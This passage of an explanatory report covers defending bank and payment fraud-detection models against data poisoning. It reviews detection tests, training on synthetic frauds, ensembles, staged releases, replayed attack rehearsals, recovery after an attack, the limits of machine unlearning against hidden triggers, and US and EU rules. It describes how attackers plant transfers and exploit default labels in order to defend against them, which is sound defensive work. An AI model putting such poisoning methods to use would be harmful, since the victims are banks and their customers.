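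### Tests made to recognise poison

Pawlak and colleagues try to detect poisoned data from its effect on the model, without a large trusted sample. They save a copy of the model, train the model on a new batch, and measure how much it changes, adding up the change across the network's layers. In their experiments, this total grew faster after a poisoned batch than after a clean one. The change from one early batch, assumed to be clean, sets the limit. If a later batch exceeds it, the system restores the saved copy and skips the batch. The paper describes the measure as a comparison of the model's parameters, but its published algorithm compares the layers' outputs.

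The test caught 80% of poisoned batches when the attacker had corrupted every image class in the batch, and 60% when only half the classes were corrupted. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% in the first case and 86.2% in the second, but 92% of the batches were clean, so a system that never raised an alarm would also score 92%. These figures imply that the test rejected about 7% of clean batches in the first case and 12% in the second. About half of all rejected batches were therefore clean in the first case, and more than two thirds in the second.

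This setting is still very different from fraud detection. The attacks corrupted every image in a batch, or every image in half of its classes, with effects such as blurring, and weaker versions did much less harm. At the Italian bank, planted transfers made up at most about 0.1% of the new data and resembled honest ones. A holiday or a price crash would probably change the model more than those transfers would.

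*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for poisoning with a mathematical guarantee. The test trains one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data. For each new case, it calculates how plausible every possible label is under each model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the case if no label is plausible under both.

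Here is how that would look for a bank transfer, with invented numbers and a limit of 0.05:

| Label | Plausibility, clean model | Plausibility, suspect model | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Legitimate | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

The larger value in the last column is 0.03, which is below the limit, so the test flags the transfer. If the two datasets are independent and neither has been tampered with, the chance of flagging a case is at most 1 − (1 − 0.05)², or 9.75%. An attack that succeeds by the paper's definition makes the models disagree in this way, so the test must flag it.

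The guarantee depends on conditions that a fraud stream does not meet. It assumes that the order of the clean data is irrelevant, but drift makes the order matter, and the paper excludes time series. It also covers only attacks that add a hidden trigger to existing examples, whereas a fraudster adds new examples by sending transfers. Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method only on images. Against a subtle attack, it missed 9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones. The same 3% rate would produce 3,000 false alarms per 100,000 honest transfers.

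### Training on artificial frauds

The only defence in these studies that researchers tested against poisoning on bank transfers changes the training itself. Paladini and colleagues generate frauds of the kind they expect and add them to the training data with the correct label. At each update, the bank

1. trains a preliminary model in the usual way;
2. picks random honest transfers made since the last update and changes the recipient and connection details, keeping the amount and time;
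3. recalculates the aggregated features and scores the altered transfers;
4. keeps those that the preliminary model accepts, labels them as fraud and trains the final model with them in place of the originals.

The idea is that a thief can copy a victim's usual amounts and hours but still has to send the money somewhere new, often from another device. Artificial frauds made up 10% to 50% of the fraud examples, depending on the detector. The table gives the average theft from 30 victims over two months, across the three attack strategies.

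| Detector | No knowledge: without and with defence | Full knowledge: without and with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | €256,000 → €63,000 | €673,000 → €295,000 |
| SVM | €291,000 → €25,000 | €920,000 → €247,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 → €114,000 | €502,000 → €326,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 → €4,000 | €294,000 → €89,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 → €1,000 | €424,000 → €102,000 |
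| Random forest plus network for unusual transfers | €53,000 → €49,000 | €274,000 → €207,000 |

The last detector, which the paper calls the active-learning model, is the exception. According to the paper's introduction, when the defence did not stop the attack completely, it cut theft by 32% to 96% against attackers with limited knowledge. In the detailed results, the 32% is an increase, from about €47,000 to €61,000, in one test of the active-learning model. In the other five tests of that model against attackers with limited knowledge, theft fell by 13% to 71%. For the other five detectors, the cuts ranged from 45% to 100%. When the bank updated weekly instead of fortnightly, the attacker sometimes gained up to 39% more from the active-learning model. Each figure is an average of only three runs with randomly chosen victims, so small increases may be due to chance.

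The defence cut theft by 18% to 84% when attackers had full knowledge, a range that includes the active-learning model. The detectors still almost never flagged these attackers' frauds, because the attackers could test each one in advance. But the attackers found fewer victims they could rob without being noticed.

The defence works mainly by blocking the first fraud against each victim. Once one gets through, later ones are not much easier to catch. In one test of the SVM, the defence cut total theft by 91%, but the amount stolen grew by an average of 204% a week, compared with 105% without it. Artificial frauds therefore protect against the evasion that makes poisoning possible, but they do not repair a model or a profile that has already changed.

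The defence raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly flags 500 of every 10,000 honest transfers would flag 565 to 915 with the defence. Many of these probably come from honest customers who pay someone new while travelling or after changing phones, since their transfers look like the artificial frauds. The researchers allowed the false alarm rate to double at most, and the starting rates were already far above the 0.1% Stripe reports. Nobody appears to have measured how well the defence works, or how many false alarms it adds, at such a low rate.

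The test favoured the defence in some ways. The same team designed the attack and the artificial frauds, and both involved a thief who uses a separate connection. A criminal who takes over transfers on the victim's own device would keep the victim's connection details, so the defence would have less information to work with. The method also assumes that the training data were clean before the attack began.

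### Why outlier filters fail

Paladini and colleagues compared their defence with two filters that look for unusual transfers before training: an autoencoder and a method based on distances to neighbouring transfers. Neither gave a consistent benefit. Averaged over the attack strategies, the change in theft ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise, and the researchers attributed this variation to the choice of victims.

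Outlier filters miss the planted transfers because the attacker imitates the victim, making them resemble ordinary transfers. In a volatile market, a filter could even make the training data worse by removing the first honest payments by shopping agents, or the transfers of customers selling in a crash, while keeping the disguised frauds. Outlier filters are still useful for catching data errors, such as amounts in the wrong currency.

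A standard robust training method from image recognition did little better. It adds small, calculated changes to the training examples so that the model learns to resist them. With the neural network, it reduced theft by 4% to 6% when the attacker knew something about the detector, but theft rose by 13% when the attacker knew nothing.

### Ensembles that change their weights

Instead of relying on one model, a bank can combine several and shift weight towards those that have recently done best. In *FraudBench* (2023), Maniscalchi tested this with 42 models, made by training each of six algorithms on seven sets of synthetic frauds. After each prediction, the weight *w* of a model changes according to

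*w*(new) = *w*(old) · exp(−*η* · *m*),

where *m* measures the model's loss and *η* sets how quickly the weights react. The system then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. A false alarm counts as a €100 loss and a missed fraud as the full amount of the transfer.

Maniscalchi tested the models on 12 weeks of transfers from the Italian bank, adding one of six types of fraud each week.

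| How the type of fraud changed | Simple majority vote | Online weighting | Best single model in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | €7.3 million | €1.14 million | €1.05 million |
| To whatever hurt the leading model most | €20.5 million | €5.1 million | €5.0 million |
| In a fixed rotation | €12.4 million | €2.94 million | €2.88 million |

Across the three tests, online weighting produced losses that were on average 83% lower than the average model's. It never beat the best single model, but it came within 8% each time without anyone needing to know in advance which model would be best. The best model in the random test was different from the best model in the other two.

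These tests covered changing fraud tactics, not poisoning. The 42 models did not retrain, and their weights changed after each prediction according to the correct answer. With default labels, the same rule could shift weight to the wrong models. Suppose one model flags an undisputed fraud and another accepts it. The bank's records show a false alarm, so the model that was right loses weight. If it loses 1% of its weight each time, 100 undisputed frauds would turn an equal split between the two models into 27 to 73 in favour of the one that misses them.

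Amazon's FraudFox depends on correct labels in the same way. A bank using such an ensemble could update the weights only from investigators' findings and the trusted sample. The ensemble would adapt more slowly, but if the underlying models stay fixed, an attacker can at worst change a few dozen weights, which are easy to reset. Maniscalchi also notes that customer behaviour may have changed considerably since the data were collected in 2014 and 2015.

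### Releasing the new model beside the old one

A new model that passes every test can first run in the background, scoring live payments while the old model makes the decisions. The team can compare the two models' scores within hours and stop an update that would suddenly accept far more transfers in one segment, whether the cause is poisoning or a software fault. This comparison will miss a slow attack that changes the scores only slightly with each update.

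In the next stage, the new model decides for a small group of customers. This limits losses, but the group has too few frauds to measure them well. At a bank with 10,000 transactions a day and a fraud rate of 0.2%, 5% of customers produce about one fraud a day. The team would need around 350 frauds, almost a year's worth, to notice a fall in recall from 70% to 60%. The background stage provides much more data for the comparison because both models score all 20 frauds a day, although the labels still arrive late. The bank should assign linked accounts to the same group. Otherwise, one person could send payments to both models and compare the outcomes.

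The delays from these controls add up. With a one-month wait for labels, weekly updates, a week of running the new model in the background and a week of limited release, a genuine market change can take more than seven weeks to affect decisions for every customer. In a fast-changing market, that delay may do more harm than the poisoning attack the controls are meant to prevent.

The bank can shorten the delay by quickly releasing changes that raise fraud scores and holding back those that lower them, especially for large transfers that are hard to reverse. Changes that lower scores need more caution because undisputed frauds make a model more lenient. The drawback is that the bank goes on blocking honest customers with new habits until the slower change arrives. False disputes push scores up, so the bank should also hold back a sudden rise for a single shop.

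## Rehearsing an attack and recovering from one

Controls that work well on their own can interfere with each other, so a firm should test them together before it needs them. It can do this offline by replaying copies of its historical data with simulated poison added.

### Replaying a calm and a volatile period

The team picks two periods of equal length, such as eight ordinary weeks and eight weeks that include a price crash or a big sale. For each period it needs the raw transactions, the date on which each label arrived or changed, and the model in service on the first day. It needs raw transactions rather than just computed features because, as Paladini and colleagues point out, editing features directly may create a history that no sequence of payments could produce.

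The team then runs through the period one day at a time. It adds planted frauds to the accounts of randomly chosen customers, scores every transaction and adds the accepted ones to the customers' profiles. Accepted planted frauds get the default label at the usual age and enter the next update. Alarms, waiting periods and caps operate as they would in production. When the system flags a planted fraud, the team freezes that account. The rehearsal has to run on separate storage so that no planted fraud reaches the live training data.

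Each period needs four runs. The table shows invented fraud losses over eight weeks.

| Run | Calm period | Volatile period |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps updating, no attack | €200,000 | €320,000 |
| Model keeps updating, attack | €290,000 | €500,000 |
| Model stays fixed, no attack | €230,000 | €450,000 |
| Model stays fixed, attack | €300,000 | €570,000 |

In the volatile period, the attack adds €180,000 to the updating model's losses and €120,000 to the fixed model's. Retraining on poisoned data therefore accounts for about €60,000 of the updating model's added losses, and the rest comes from evasion and distorted customer profiles. But the fixed model loses €70,000 more than the updating one during the attack, because it does not adapt to market changes. A firm that reacted by stopping all updates for eight weeks would therefore have lost more.

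The testers should use the same victims in all four runs and repeat the whole exercise with many random sets of victims, because the choice of victims can change the results.

If the tested model accepts a payment that the firm originally blocked, nobody knows whether that payment was fraudulent, and repeating the replay won't reveal it. The testers should report these cases separately instead of counting them as legitimate.

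### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost | All accepted fraud minus money recovered, compared with the run without an attack | Counting only the planted frauds, although a damaged model may also accept others |
| Time to detection | Days from the first planted fraud to the first alarm that leads staff to one | Leaving out attacks that nobody detected |
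| Victims protected | Share of victims whose accounts the firm freezes before they lose more than a set amount, such as €500 | Counting victims as protected after they have lost thousands |
| False alarms | Legitimate transactions flagged, plus drift alarms in the run without an attack | Counting only one of the two |
| Honest customers blocked | Number of different customers with at least one blocked legitimate payment | Counting payments, which hides repeated blocks of the same people |

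Leaving out undetected attacks can badly distort the average time to detection. Suppose the team finds the attack in four of ten trials, after 5, 9, 14 and 20 days. The average is 12 days, but in the other six trials the attacker was still active and undetected when the eight weeks ended.

Models are comparable only if they produce similar numbers of false alarms. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) measures recall at a false positive rate of 5%, a measure they say fraud detection clients typically impose. A payment firm should use its own rate, which may be far lower.

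To weigh missed frauds against false alarms, a team can use the loss formula that Bhatt and Sharma applied to Bitcoin:

loss = cost of a missed fraud × missed frauds + cost of a false alarm × false alarms.

Whether a defence is worth using can depend on how much more a missed fraud costs than a false alarm. Suppose a defence cuts missed frauds from 60 to 40 but raises false alarms from 360 to 600. If a missed fraud costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the total loss rises from 960 to 1,000 times the cost of one false alarm, so the defence isn't worth using. If it costs 25 times as much, the loss falls from 1,860 to 1,600. The team should therefore agree on the ratio before it sees the results.

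Testing only on calm data makes nearly every defence look better than it is. In a calm market, alarm limits are narrow, so the 40 planted transfers in the earlier example set off an alarm that they would not set off in a volatile one. Investigators keep up with their alerts, and a one-month wait for labels does little harm because last month's customers behave much like this month's. The team should also choose its alarm limits and cut-off scores using data from before the crash under test, since limits fitted to that crash will suit it unusually well.

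### What public datasets can test

The Bank Account Fraud suite by Jesus and colleagues contains six datasets, each with one million applications for online bank accounts. To protect real applicants' privacy, the applications are artificial, produced by a generative network trained on a real bank's data with noise added. The data cover eight months but record only the month of each application, so they can't be used to replay daily or weekly updates. Each row is a separate application with its features already calculated, so a planted row cannot distort a customer's later rows.

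Two of the six datasets contain deliberate changes over time. In Variant IV, the fraud rate is 0.3% in one age group and 1.7% in the other for six months, then 1.5% in both. In Variant V, two added columns help identify fraud for six months and then stop helping, much as a useful signal fades once fraudsters learn to avoid it. Models trained on the first six months did worse on both variants than on similar datasets without the change. The suite can therefore be used to test how a model performs after a known shift, but not how it performs under a slow attack on customers' accounts.

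Artificial data may also lack the patterns that investigators rely on. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) tests generators on timing, payment frequency and links between accounts. The timing and frequency tests use IEEE-CIS, a set of 590,540 real online card payments. The paper describes IEEE-CIS as the richest public source of repeated transactions by the same card identifier, but one identifier covers 14,932 payments, so that identifier is very unlikely to represent a single customer.

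The Elliptic data include a real market shock and real criminals, but *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) notes that each of the 49 snapshots covers less than about three hours. The snapshots are two weeks apart, so the data cover under 1% of the period and would miss most of an attack that builds up day by day.

The leaked future information in Elliptic's features is now easier to avoid. Liang and colleagues used a public map that links 99.5% of the transactions to the Bitcoin ledger, recalculated each address's features from earlier transactions only, and released their code. Testers could adapt this method to add planted transactions and recalculate the features they affect.

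| Data | Time order | Drift | Label delay | Attackers | Customer histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Account Fraud suite | Month only | Monthly changes copied from a real bank, plus artificial shifts | Not recorded | Artificial copies of real fraud | No |
| IEEE-CIS | Time of each payment | Real, with unknown causes | Not recorded | Real fraudsters | Partly, through card identifiers |
| Elliptic and Elliptic++ | 49 short snapshots | Real, including a market closure | Not recorded | Real criminals, no known poisoning | By address, after reconstruction |
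| A firm's own records | Exact | Real | Yes, if the firm keeps old labels | Real fraudsters, some never discovered | Yes |

None of the public datasets records when each label became known, so testers have to invent the labelling delays or take them from a firm's own disputes. Zeng and colleagues observe that many defences for financial AI have been tested only on simplified benchmarks, and that private data make results hard to reproduce. Public data are good enough to check that the test software works, but estimates of money lost should come from the firm's own records.

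### Recovering in the right order

When the evidence points to poisoning, the firm should take these steps:

1. Stop all updates, including any that a drift alarm would trigger, and save the current model, data and labels as evidence.
2. Return to a model version that predates the suspected data, together with its cut-off score.
3. Cover the gap with fixed rules and manual review.
4. Trace transactions linked to the known frauds, check them and correct their labels.
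5. Rebuild the aggregated features from the corrected history.
6. Retrain the model on the corrected data.
7. Compare the new model with the restored one and the suspect one on the trusted sample, then release it in stages.

The right version to restore depends on when the bad data entered training, which can be well after the first fraud. If undisputed payments are labelled legitimate by default and enter training after a month, a fraud planted on 1 March cannot affect the model through that label until about 1 April. A version from late March is therefore still clean, and more up to date than one from February. If investigators later find an earlier fraud, the team has to restore an older version. If the model updates after every transaction, the team needs to save copies at regular intervals.

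Restoring the model does not undo the attacker's changes to customers' profiles. In the earlier example, five accepted frauds raised a customer's average transfer from €120 to about €342. Whichever model it restored, a bank that accepts transfers of up to four times the average would still accept almost €1,370 from this customer, instead of €480. Until step 5 is complete, the fixed rules should use only transfers that the bank has verified.

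The distorted profile also corrupts the training data for legitimate transactions. If the customer makes a genuine transfer of €300 after the frauds, it is recorded in the training data as 0.9 times the customer's average instead of 2.5 times. Deleting the five frauds does not correct that row. The bank therefore has to fix the labels, then recalculate the features of the customer's every later transaction, before it retrains the model.

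Restoring an old model may be dangerous if the market has really changed. In the Elliptic data, a model trained before the dark market closed detected almost none of the illicit transactions afterwards. The firm should test the restored model on recent checked transactions before relying on it. It can also run both versions and act on the higher score. This prevents a poisoned update from lowering a payment's score below the old model's, but it produces more false alarms. If each model flags 40 payments a day, with 25 in common, investigators get 55 alerts instead of 40.

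Manual review is most realistic when the suspected segment is small. The bank with 190 late transfers to new foreign accounts a week would have to check about 27 a day, well within the capacity of a team that handles 100 a day.

To trace the attack, investigators start from confirmed frauds and look for other accounts with the same recipients, devices or addresses. They check those accounts' transactions, follow any new links and continue until random checks of the next group find no more fraud. They should keep transactions they can't resolve out of training, but the team should not delete a whole suspicious segment. In the example with 30 known frauds, 50 undisputed frauds and 70 honest transfers, removing everything labelled "legitimate" would leave only frauds, and the new model would learn to reject every such transfer.

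Relabelling can also leave the training data with too high a fraud rate after the attack. With correct labels, 80 of the 150 transfers (53%) are fraudulent. That was the true rate during the attack, but the rate may fall back to 30% if the attacker gives up. A team can keep the 50 relabelled frauds as examples and reduce their weight once the attack has clearly ended.

### Can a model unlearn the poison?

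Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image and text models. Given the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training, none of the methods consistently matched retraining without those examples.

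Results depended heavily on the type of attack. When 2.5% of the training images were altered to damage the image model's general performance, its accuracy was 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% achieved by retraining. The same method typically failed against attacks on particular images. Two methods that push the model away from the poisoned examples reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that training on clean data does not reverse.

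A fraud team would rarely have a complete list of the poisoned records. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains that even full retraining is then an imperfect standard, because unidentified poison remains in the data. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) hid a trigger in an image classifier and assumed that the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned images. The attack still worked 76% to 100% of the time after the model was retrained without those images.

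Editing one layer of the network cut this to between 1.5% and 7.8%. But the earlier layers still contained the trigger, and the attack returned after one to ten further training steps. In a fraud model that updates daily, such a repair might not last long. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no test of a model's outputs can show that the information is gone, since a model can give the same outputs while still storing it. A bank that tests only fraud scores can therefore establish only that the model behaves well on those tests.

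Wrong default labels may be easier to dilute than a hidden trigger. In the segment where 50 undisputed frauds lowered the recorded fraud rate from 30% to 20%, removing 40 of them would raise it to 27%, while removing only five would barely change it. An attack built around one unusual recipient or pattern could be harder to dilute, like a hidden trigger.

The evidence closest to fraud detection comes from network security. In *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets*, Magalhães, Maia and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger in 0.01% of about 692,000 training records. The attack succeeded almost every time, and retraining without those records cut its success rate to 6%.

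Their faster method divides the data into five parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the predictions. To remove a record, it retrains only the model for the part that contained it. Most of the protection came from dividing the data. The attack's success rate was only 7% to 8% before any unlearning, because the four clean models outweighed the infected one, and 6% to 8% afterwards. The researchers had put all the poison in one part, whereas a fraudster's payments would probably be spread across all five unless the bank kept linked accounts together.

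Other results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that nearly eliminated hidden triggers and recovered much of the performance lost to wrong labels. The method needs only a small set of similarly corrupted examples, but it adjusts a neural network's weights, which a random forest doesn't have. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a method for text summarisers, assumes that poisoned examples can be identified by the model's error on them. This may not be true of frauds that imitate a customer's normal transfers.

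There appears to be no published test of unlearning on frauds with default labels. Most fraud teams have little reason to risk using it, because the models they use are quick to retrain. Magalhães and colleagues retrained theirs on 2.2 million records in about four seconds.

If a linear model depends on the data only through sums, the bank can subtract the bad rows from those sums instead of retraining and get the same model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues confirmed this in 2,400 deletion requests. After a profile attack, the bank would also have to subtract the victim's honest rows and add them back with corrected features.

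### What reviewers can require

In April 2026, US banking agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk, SR 11-7 (2011), and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and non-generative, non-agentic AI, including ordinary fraud classifiers. It does not cover simple fixed rules or language-model agents that investigate alerts.

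Several of its recommended practices support the tests described here. They include testing on data from after the training period, comparing predictions with real outcomes, monitoring for changes in customers and markets, and critical review by independent experts. When a model deteriorates, the bank may need to adjust it, rebuild it or add overlays, which are corrections applied to its output. The same principles apply to models from suppliers, even when the suppliers won't share their code or data.

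These practices are not binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, states that supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance. The agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An internal reviewer can therefore require a poisoning test under the bank's own policy, but cannot claim that the guidance requires one. The agencies said in April that they planned to request information on banks' use of AI.

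The EU's AI Act is more specific, but its rules on poisoning apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems that keep learning must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and they must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the listed threats include data poisoning and evasion, and that protection should be proportionate to the risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

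A classifier used only to detect fraud is generally outside this category, because Annex III of the Act lists systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. If a bank also uses its fraud score to decide who gets credit, the exception may not cover that second use. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so a firm with a high-risk system needs to check the date now in force.

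The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, separately requires banks, payment firms and authorised crypto-asset service providers to report major incidents. It does not apply to ordinary online shops. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an update within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the latest update.

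DORA covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a firm's systems and harm its data or services. An intruder rewriting fraud labels would qualify. It is less clear whether DORA covers a fraudster who sends payments through the normal channel and benefits from default labels. Because DORA's reporting deadlines are short and a diagnosis can take weeks, the firm should decide in advance who classifies a suspected attack and record when staff first had reason to believe it was real.

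Reviewers can also ask the team to demonstrate a recovery. They choose a past date without warning, and the team restores that day's model and cut-off score, corrects a set of labels, rebuilds the profiles of 100 customers and retrains. In the volatile replay, the attack added about €3,200 a day to losses. At that rate, taking two weeks to recover instead of three days would add about €35,000 to losses.
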